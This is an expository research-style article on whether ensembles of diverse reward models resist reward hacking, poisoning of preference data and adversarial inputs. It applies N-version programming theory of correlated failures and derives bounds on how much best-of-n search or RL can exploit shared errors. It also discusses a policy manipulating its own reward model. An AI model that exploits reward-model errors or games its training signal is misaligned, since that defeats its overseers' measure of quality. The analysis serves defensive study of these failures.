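# Can ensembles of diverse reward models give independent protection against manipulation?

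## Reward models, three ways to manipulate them, and what independence would mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how good the response is. Developers of large language models train reward models on human or AI preferences because people can compare two answers far more easily than they can write a formula for helpfulness. They then use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several of its responses. Training with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

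A reward model only estimates quality, so a policy trained on its scores is rewarded for the model's errors as well as for real quality. One proposed defence is to score each response with several reward models and combine the results. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) describe the hope that if the models make different mistakes, averaging can keep a response from succeeding by exploiting only one model. This depends on the mistakes being different, and staying different while an attacker or a training process searches for ones to exploit.

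### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts with pairs. An annotator, human or AI, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers usually take an existing language model and, as Lambert explains, add a small linear layer (a "head") that turns the model's internal representation of the end of the text into a single number. What connects these numbers to the annotators' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

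P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, the formula turns the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and the next update raises B's score relative to A's. Training repeats this over tens of thousands of pairs, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls logistic regression on reward differences. The Bradley-Terry objective remains typical, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026).

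The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model can therefore add a different constant to its scores for every prompt without fitting the data any worse. This is harmless for a single model, but it complicates combining scores from several models.

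An LLM judge does a similar job without this training. It is an ordinary language model that receives the prompt, the responses and written instructions on how to judge them, and produces a verdict or a grade. The members of an ensemble can be individual reward models or LLM judges.

### Two ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective has two terms:

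maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the policy at the start of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities π gives to responses have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) defines the penalty for each response as β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. If training makes a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward.

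The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it does not correct the reward model. Developers also want the policy to move where the improvement is real.

Best-of-n selection is simpler and changes no parameters. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The distance from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. But the method still searches for high scores, so a response that the reward model overrates has an advantage over a good one that it scores accurately.

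### Poisoning, adversarial inputs and overoptimization

Reward models can go wrong in many ways. For the purposes of defence it helps to ask who causes the error, and when.

An attacker poisons a model before or during its training. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an adversary's control over a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. For reward models, the natural target is the preference data. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attacker who searches a preference dataset for suitable pairs and flips their labels, so that the trained model gives higher scores to, for instance, longer text. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) considers an attacker who injects new pairs instead, and argues that the threat is realistic because developers commonly train on public and sometimes uncurated preference data.

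An adversarial input is used after training. The attacker leaves the reward model unchanged and constructs a response that it will overrate. In research on image and text classifiers, the term usually means an ordinary input with a small change that alters the prediction. Against a reward model, the attacker can also write the whole response from scratch, because only the gap between score and quality matters. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful if it produces two responses that the reward model ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the opposite order. Two near-identical responses can meet that test by luck, so the paper also uses a stricter test, in which the attacked model must score the response above the average for ordinary responses while the response's true reward is at least 1.96 standard deviations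 below their average true reward.

Overoptimization can happen without an attacker. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive it from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In one of their examples, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length. The policy's answers grow longer and eventually pass the range in which length was related to quality, but the score keeps rising, even though neither the policy nor the reward model has malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

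To observe overoptimization, a researcher needs a measure of true quality, and human ratings are expensive at the scale required. Gao and colleagues therefore used one large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized against a small model while tracking the gold score. Most later experiments on ensembles use some version of this setup. By design, it leaves out one source of error, the difference between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want.

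Definitions of overoptimization differ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which increasing the reward model's score strictly lowers the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues also use the term when optimizing one reward model fails to improve the score from another. The wider definition, which includes cases where true quality stalls or falls while the score rises, is more useful here because a defence that turns a decline into a plateau has not made the score trustworthy.

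The three kinds of manipulation overlap somewhat. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input, requires the attacker to act both before and after training. Gao and colleagues set aside a case they call adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy itself manipulates the reward model. They considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not carry over to models that could. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, so a developer who works only from a list of security threats will not find ordinary overoptimization on it.

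### How an ensemble combines its scores

Dietterich (2000), in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, defines an ensemble, for the case of classifiers, as a set whose individual decisions are combined in some way, typically by a vote. Reward models produce numbers, which leaves more choice in the aggregation rule. Invented scores from three members show how the common rules behave:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
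|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| B: poor answer that one member overrates | 4.0, 0.1, −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.61 |
| C: poor answer that all members overrate | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.84 |

The mean picks B, the wrong response, because one large error outweighs two correct low scores. The other rules pick A. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean offers no protection against a single member that overestimates badly enough, whereas the minimum works as long as at least one member does not overestimate. They also use a rule similar to the one in the last column, subtracting the variance of the members' scores, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the mean. The drawback of the minimum is that one mistakenly low score is enough to make a good response lose.

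Response C beats A under every rule. The members agree about it, so neither the lowest score nor the spread gives any warning.

All of this assumes that the members' scores share a scale, but each model may add its own constant for each prompt. A member that adds 5 to every score on some prompt will rarely supply the minimum there, so the ensemble in effect loses a member. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small term during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Afrin and Shihab rescale afterwards by subtracting a typical value from each judge's score and dividing by a measure of the spread of that judge's scores, using data kept separate from training and from the final test.

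### What members can differ in

The least compute-intensive way to get several reward models is to repeat the last stage of training with different random seeds. The resulting group is called a finetune ensemble. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, the seed determines the starting values of the scoring head and the order of the training data. Everything else in the training setup is the same, including the pretrained language model.

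Developers can also vary the preference data. Bukharin and colleagues describe members that train on different splits of one dataset, which is related to much older techniques that train each member on its own random sample of the examples. Developers can also vary the annotators. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons.

Differences from pretraining onward cost much more. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, and built pretrain ensembles out of them. Even these members had the same architecture and drew their text from the same corpus; only the seed was different, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. To vary architecture and pretraining source together, the practical course is to take models from different organisations. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*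 (2026) does so with LLM judges from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averages their scores. (The Qwen judge was also the policy in training, an odd position for a member of a defence.)

Reward models from different companies can still make the same errors, because the companies may have pretrained on much the same web pages and bought similar preference data.

### Three claims that go by the name of independence

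People who say that diverse reward models give independent protection may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

They may mean that failures are statistically independent, so that one member's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. A researcher can check this by running all members on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. If two members each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they should both fail on about 100. A count of 400 would refute independence. Building the members separately does not guarantee independence. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are probabilistically independent because the voters do not influence one another, since voters who have never met may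 rely on the same misleading evidence. Engineers first tested the assumption of independence on separately written software, long before anyone trained a reward model.

Independence may instead mean that attacks do not transfer between members. To test this, a researcher builds adversarial inputs against one member and measures how the others score them. Low scores from the others support the claim, at least for that method of attack. They reveal little about shared failures on ordinary inputs, since the members might all misjudge the same hard questions even if an attack tuned to one model's quirks doesn't affect the rest. They also don't rule out an input that fools every member, because an attacker who can query the whole ensemble can search against the combined score without relying on transfer.

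The most modest claim is that the ensemble does better than a single member. A higher gold reward, or fewer errors, under the same amount of optimization would support it. Much of the published evidence on reward models is of this type, including the finding that ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it. The choice of member matters because beating the average one is easier than beating the best, and a developer with a single reward model might have had either.

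An ensemble can also do better than its members when their errors are far from independent. Suppose three members each fail on 10 per cent of inputs. All three fail together on 5 per cent, and each fails alone on another 5 per cent. A majority vote then fails on 5 per cent, half the rate of any member, which would look like a success in most experiments.

In the ideal case, the three members still fail on 10 per cent of inputs each, but independently. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. A majority vote is wrong in either event, so it fails on 2.8 per cent of inputs. All three fail together one-fiftieth as often as in the case with shared failures. This rate is the one that matters for a cautious rule such as taking the minimum score, which goes wrong only when every member overrates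 the response.

Adding more members would quickly improve the ideal figures. With five members, a majority would fail on less than 1 per cent of inputs, and all five would fail together on one input in 100,000. These figures make ensembles attractive as a safeguard, not just as a way to improve accuracy modestly.

However, these percentages apply to inputs chosen without regard to the scores. In the ideal case, all three members should overrate about one in 1,000 randomly drawn responses, and best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning and deliberate attack are all ways of finding that one. We therefore need to know how close real reward models come to the ideal figures on ordinary inputs, and how much of the protection remains under a search for inputs on which they all fail.

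## Probability models of why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers once hoped for the same independence from separately written programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, and the finished system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the wrong probability that they fail together, even if the teams never communicate. Their model became well known as an explanation for an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

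### Some inputs are harder than others

The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might plausibly write from the specification. On most inputs nearly all of these programs work, but on some inputs many fail. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later work calls it the difficulty function. The inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution that reflects ordinary use.

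A single program then fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over all inputs. For two programs, start with one particular input. Because the teams worked separately, one program's failure on x has no bearing on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise.

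Suppose that half of all possible programs fail on each of the most difficult 2 per cent of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. A program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs picked at random would both fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of inputs. But they both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.5 per cent of all inputs and fifty times the predicted rate.

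The two programs fail together because some inputs are difficult for both, even though neither program copied the other's mistake. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, and the chance that the second also fails rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain this as the difference between conditional and unconditional independence. Conditional on the input, the failures are independent, so someone who already knows the input learns nothing about the second program from the first one's failure. Unconditionally, when the input is unknown, the first program's failure makes the second's more likely. Anyone deploying the system needs the unconditional rate. In the paper's small example, with five inputs and four possible programs, one program fails on 0.58 per cent of runs on average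 and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37 per cent, whereas independence would give about 0.003 per cent.

A low failure rate is not evidence that systems fail independently. If systems fail only on a fraction q of inputs, all equally difficult, joint failures are 1/q times as common as independence predicts, however difficult those inputs are. They are 50 times as common when q is 2 per cent and 1,000 times as common when q is 0.1 per cent. When difficulty varies little between inputs, assuming independence causes only a small error, even if failures are frequent. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails with probability 0.26, compared with the 0.25 that independence predicts.

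Extra versions help less than expected, and sometimes not at all. In the example with 2 per cent difficult inputs, a majority vote among any odd number of programs still fails on 1 per cent of inputs, because on the difficult ones a majority is as likely to be wrong as a single program. If 60 per cent of programs fail on each difficult input, adding programs increases the failure rate on those inputs to 65 per cent for a majority of three and 68 per cent for a majority of five. A system that needs only one working version does better. In the original example, all five versions fail on about one input in 1,600, compared with one in ten billion if their failures were independent.

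Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, which they thought reasonable to expect in practice. In this case, no more than a tenth of programs fail on any given input, and the average program fails once in 5,000 runs. A voting system would then need seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion runs, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

These figures are all averages over the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair may have no failures in common. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, illustrate how much pairs can vary. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands, both might fail together only once in ten million, making the second version extremely useful, or as often as once in 10,000, making it useless. They think it prudent to expect more joint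 failures than independence predicts, but only counting the joint failures of the actual pair can show how many more.

### Different methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version its own development method, and therefore its own difficulty function. A manager might, for example, require the second team to use a different programming language. The same steps as before now give

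P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. It is negative when inputs that are difficult under method A tend to be easy under method B. The two systems then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose methods A and B each have a difficulty of 0.5 on 2 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest. If these are the same inputs for both methods, the joint failure rate stays at 0.5 per cent. If half of A's difficult inputs are also difficult under B, the rate is 0.25 per cent. It falls to 0.01 per cent, the rate under independence, when the overlap is one in fifty of A's difficult inputs, as expected by chance. With no overlap, the versions never fail together. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from removing positive covariance, and going below the independent rate can reduce joint failures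 by only another 0.01 percentage points.

For two reward models, zero covariance would mean that training method B is no more likely to overrate the responses A tends to overrate than it is to overrate others. Negative covariance would require B to be especially reliable where A is weak. Opposite biases could achieve this. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes pairs of faults in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. In each pair, one program's faulty output was always 1 and the other's was always 0, so whenever one was wrong the other was right. Something similar might happen with reward models if one learned from annotators who like long answers and the other from annotators who like short ones. Padding would then raise the first score and lower the second. But both groups may also like flattery or a confident tone, and the covariance depends on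 all of these features together.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and suggest that the possibility may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply the model to image classifiers and conclude that different difficulty functions will produce negatively correlated failures. The model doesn't support this conclusion, because two different difficulty functions can still be positively correlated.

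The second member of an ensemble also has to be reliable. If a developer pairs method A from the example with a method B that fails at random on 60 per cent of inputs, the covariance is zero. Yet the two versions fail together on 0.6 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.5 per cent for two versions made by method A. A developer who adds a weak reward model to an ensemble for diversity may likewise get more joint failures than with a second model built by the original method.

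The aggregation rule matters too. Taking the minimum of several reward scores resembles a system that fails only if every version fails. For such systems, Littlewood and colleagues report a proof that spreading the versions evenly over the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five versions and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split beats 3-1-1. Majority voting, which resembles taking the median, has no such guarantee. Suppose three blocks of inputs each make up 5 per cent of the total. Version A always fails on blocks 1 and 2, B on blocks 2 and 3, and C on blocks 1 and 3. Each version fails on 10 per cent of inputs, and the three never all fail at once. But each block makes two versions fail, so the majority is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, whereas three identical copies of A would be wrong on only 10 per cent.

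### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The correlation between the errors of each pair of members is a natural check on diversity, but with three or more members, these correlations do not determine how often all the members fail together. Suppose four kinds of input are equally common, and members A and B each fail on two of them. The table gives two possible versions of a third member, C.

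| Kind of input | A | B | C, first case | C, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | fails | works |
| 2 | fails | works | works | fails |
| 3 | works | fails | works | fails |
| 4 | works | works | fails | works |

Pairwise correlations between failures don't determine how often all the members of an ensemble fail together. Consider two ensembles of three reward models. In the first, either all three models fail on an input or exactly one does, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. In the second, either exactly two models fail or none do, again with four equally likely outcomes. In both ensembles, each model fails on half of inputs and any two fail together on a quarter, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of inputs in the first ensemble and never in the second, whereas full independence would give one eighth.

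*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states the general result that, for three or more models, no statistic computed from pairwise correlations can identify the rate at which all of them fail. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe a chance of joint failure that varies from input to input.

Chen also analyzes a case in which this gap grows with the size of the group. With probability π, an input makes every model fail. Otherwise each model fails independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is then

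π + (1 − π) · α^m

With π at 0.01 and α at 0.1, two models fail together on 1.99 per cent of inputs and ten models on 1 per cent. Adding an eleventh model barely lowers the rate, because every model fails on that remaining 1 per cent. A single-factor Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, has no such floor when fitted to the pairwise correlations, and its predicted rate of joint failure keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. Chen finds signs of a floor among released language models. For an ensemble that takes the minimum score, π matters most, and a developer can estimate it only by counting the responses that every member overrates.

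### From programs to reward models

Nothing in the mathematics is specific to programming, so the terms have fairly natural counterparts.

| Software models | Reward models |
|---|---|
| Input | A prompt with a response to score |
| Distribution of inputs in use | The responses that the policy produces |
| Specification | The annotators' instructions and recorded preferences |
| Failure | A score far above the response's quality |
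| Difficulty θ(x) | The share of reward models, trained by one method, that overrate x |
| Development method | Architecture, pretraining data, preference data and training procedure |
| Version | The result of one training run |

Bishop found that omissions and ambiguities in specifications were a major cause of common faults in early software experiments, because programmers filled the gaps in similar ways. Reward models have only a rough equivalent of a specification, because labelled pairs, rather than a document, define a good answer. If annotators regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, reward models trained on their choices will tend to learn the same preference. Confident wrong answers then have high difficulty under every architecture.

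In principle, researchers could estimate a response's difficulty, θ, for reward models by training many of them with one method and counting how many overrate the response. Doing the same for programs has become inexpensive. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both probability models to code written by 14 language models, requesting up to 2,000 programs from each. Reward models are much more expensive to produce, and the five pretrained models at each size in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues are too few to estimate θ precisely for individual responses.

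It is also harder to say what counts as a different development method for neural networks than it was for programmers. As Rosales and colleagues note, nobody makes a neural network's design choices explicitly; they result from the architecture, the data and the optimization. In their experiments, combining architectures increased the diversity of the classifiers' predictions, their internal activations and the parts of the image that influenced them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) used twelve language models and 224 programming problems, and found that the choice of model had the largest effect on whether programs failed together, the programming language a moderate effect, and the prompting strategy almost none. If this carries over to scoring, three differently worded prompts to one LLM judge amount to little more than one method.

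Labels such as the developer's name may also be a poor guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the outputs of 38 models to estimate how similarly they produce text. Models that produced text more similarly tended to be wrong in the same way, even after the analysis controlled for capability and similarity of meaning.

The theory can still be used when there is no exact correct output. Scores are off by varying amounts, and working with these errors directly avoids having to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Let b(x) be the average error on response x among reward models trained by one method. The errors of separately trained models scatter independently around b(x), so the covariance of two models' errors across responses is Var(b), the counterpart of Var(θ). If the two models are trained by different methods,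 A and B, the covariance is Cov(b_A, b_B). Averaging over more models reduces the scatter but does not change b(x).

Measuring the errors is harder, because the gold model makes errors too. Any error it shares with the members goes unmeasured, and any error only it makes looks like one that all the members share.

Both probability models assume that the versions are separate draws. Reward models that share training data or are built on the same pretrained model violate this assumption. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the theory to cover "common influences", meaning anything variable that affects both developments, such as a shared set of test cases. The probability of joint failure then gains a third term, the covariance that the common influences create on each input, averaged over inputs.

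Members of a finetune ensemble, which share a pretrained base, can be more likely to fail together than reward models with separately pretrained bases. Suppose that half of the pretrained models a method might produce lead to reward models that overrate a given response 90 per cent of the time, and the other half lead to reward models that overrate it 10 per cent of the time. Overall, θ is 0.5 for this response. Two reward models with separately pretrained bases both overrate it with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they share a base, the probability is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², which is 0.41.

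Salako and Strigini prove in general that, for two developments of the same kind, replacing a common influence with two independent draws from the same distribution never increases the expected rate of joint failure. By analogy, members of a pretrain ensemble should fail together no more often, on average, than members of a finetune ensemble trained in the same way. But the proof requires everything else to stay the same. Splitting one preference dataset between two members gives them separate data but leaves each with less, which may make both worse.

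Salako and Strigini treat programmers' similar schooling as a source of shared blind spots, which make some inputs harder for every team even if the teams work in isolation. A web corpus shared by separate pretraining runs would have the same effect on θ. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI systems and likens shared training corpora, a confounder in its own experiment, to the shared university curriculum that was a confounder in the original.

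The analogy is weakest for the inputs. Every formula above averages over a fixed distribution that does not depend on where the versions fail, but optimizing against the scores changes that distribution. If training in the running example raises the share of difficult responses from 2 to 40 per cent, joint failures rise from 0.5 to 10 per cent with no change in the reward models. An attacker also faces particular trained models rather than a population average, so one response that all of them overrate is enough for the attack to succeed, even if the methods that produced the models have zero covariance.

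## What searching for high scores does to a shared error

If three reward models each overrate 10 per cent of responses and their failures are fully independent, all three will overrate the same response one time in 1,000. If best-of-n selection draws 32 responses, the chance that at least one of them is overrated by all three models is 1 − 0.999^32, or about 3 per cent. With 1,000 responses, it is 63 per cent. Adding two more independent models would cut the chance for 1,000 responses to 1 per cent, but searching 100,000 responses would bring it back to 63 per cent.

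Independence therefore makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it. In this example, the attacker has to try ten times as many responses for each extra member. This is useful against someone who pays for every attempt, but less so against reinforcement learning, which moves the policy towards responses that scored well before and so does not have to find each bad response by luck.

Even this protection shrinks quickly if failures are correlated. For two members with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of joint failure as

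p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. Two members that each fail on 10 per cent of responses fail together on 1 per cent if ρ is zero and on 4.6 per cent if ρ is 0.4. A search of 32 responses turns up a joint failure 28 per cent of the time in the first case and 78 per cent in the second.

### How correlation limits averaging

Counting failures treats slightly and greatly inflated scores alike. Afrin and Shihab work with the size of the errors instead. They write each member's score for a response as the sum of the response's true quality, a constant offset for the prompt, and an error. The offset cannot change which response scores highest, so we can set it aside. The error varies from response to response and averages zero over the responses the policy draws.

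Let an ensemble have J members whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the summed errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

v = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If ρ is zero, v is σ²/J and keeps falling as members are added. If ρ is positive, v never falls below ρσ².

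The effective number of members restates this as the number of fully independent members that would reduce the variance equally:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they sample people in clusters, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. A few values show how little extra members add once errors are correlated:

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
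|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number describes variance and can mislead about how often an ensemble decides wrongly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) demonstrated this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* with a panel of ten LLM judges that they had measured at about 3.5 effective members. They kept the judges' votes on 2,000 pairs of responses fixed and reversed the reference labels on some pairs, so that a group of judges with a known bias counted as wrong there, almost always along with the majority. Reversing 20 per cent of the labels made the majority wrong more often, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A group that fails where the other judges succeed lowers the average correlation, even if the group is large enough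 to swing the vote.

### Shared error and disagreement

A simple model shows where the floor of ρσ² comes from. Each member's error is the sum of a shared part c, which is the same for all members, and an individual part u. If these parts are independent of each other, Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. For members trained by one method, c is the average error b(x) from the probability models of joint failure. Averaging the members' scores does not change c, and disagreement does not depend on c, only on the members' individual errors.

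Take two ensembles of five members, all equally accurate on their own, with σ² = 1:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Only individual errors | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The variance of the first ensemble's mean error is more than four times as large as the second's, even though the first looks far more trustworthy because its members hardly ever disagree. The last two columns always add up to σ², so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with more internal disagreement has the more accurate mean. A developer who doesn't know σ² can't use this, because excellent reward models would also show low disagreement.

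Changing the aggregation rule doesn't remove c, because the cautious rules differ from the mean only in how they treat individual errors.

### How much a search can gain

Best-of-n selection favors responses with large positive errors, so the variance of a typical response's error understates the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that, with offsets set aside, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

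√(2v · log n)

where n is the number of responses searched, v is the variance of the mean error, and log is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses the fact that, for any positive number λ, exp(λ × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all n responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, each term in the sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms then shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/λ + λv/2. This limit is smallest when λ = √(2 log n / v), which gives the formula. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same limit applies to it.

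With σ = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Ensemble | v | Bound, 32 responses | Bound, 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.90 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.35 |

The bound grows slowly with the search, which helps the defender. Squaring the number of responses, from 32 to 1,024, raises it by only 41 per cent. But if the errors are correlated, an attacker needs fewer responses to bring the bound for an ensemble back to 2.63, its value for a single member and 32 responses. The number required is 32 raised to the power of the effective number of members. This is about 34 million for five independent members, but only 784 for five members with a correlation of 0.4, and about 5,800 for an unlimited number of such members.

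The winning response scores at least as high as the best response in the batch, so its quality can fall short of the best response's by at most the difference between their errors. The average loss in quality is therefore at most twice the figures in the table.

These are upper bounds, and the true values can be much smaller. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates a classical result that, for a large number of independent normal errors, the formula is close to the average size of the largest one. But the response with the largest error is not always selected, because another response may be better or nearly as overrated. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and search size with normally distributed errors. The largest error in a batch averaged up to 79 per cent of the bound, while the selected response's overstatement averaged no more than 56 per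 cent.

The bound assumes that the members' scores share a common scale, that the aggregation weights are fixed in advance, that the errors average zero over the responses searched, and that the errors have thin tails. Measuring the variance doesn't show that the tails are thin. Consider an ensemble that scores almost every response correctly but overrates one in 1,000 by 32 points. The variance of its error is about 1, so the bound for a search of 1,000 responses would be 3.7 points. But a search of that size finds at least one overrated response 63 per cent of the time, so the average error of the response it selects is about 20 points.

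In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of thin tails and work only with a reward model's average squared error. They prove that best-of-n selection can then get worse once n passes a threshold. Afrin and Shihab derive another bound that requires only a known range for the scores, but they estimate that it would need around 100,000 pairs of responses to be useful on the mathematics task they tried.

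A similar bound applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if scores have thin tails under the starting policy, no trained policy can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² · KL), where σ² describes the spread of the scores and KL is the trained policy's divergence from the starting policy. The same bound holds for the ensemble's mean error, with v in place of σ². At a divergence of 10, a trained policy's average overstatement is at most 4.5 for one member, 3.2 for five members with a correlation of 0.4, and 2.8 for an unlimited number with the same correlation.

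Here the assumption about tails has to hold for much rarer responses. A policy at a divergence of 10 may write only responses that together made up one in 22,000 of the starting policy's outputs. A developer would have to find such responses to check the errors on them, and an ordinary test sample of a few thousand would probably contain none.

### Why agreement is no certificate

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores, whether disagreement or another measure, can estimate the shared error without outside information or further assumptions.

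Suppose every member gives a flattering answer 3 points and a plain answer 1 point. These scores could be correct. They could also arise if the flattering answer is worth 1 and the plain one 3, and every member overrates the first by 2 points and underrates the second by 2 points. Because the scores are the same in both cases, so is anything computed from them, including their mean, spread and correlations. None of these quantities can therefore show whether the ensemble picked the better answer.

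The general proof takes the same steps. We can take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, add it to the true quality of each response, and subtract it from every member's error. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so no score changes, but the shared error changes by h. Since h can be almost anything, the scores place no limit on the shared error.

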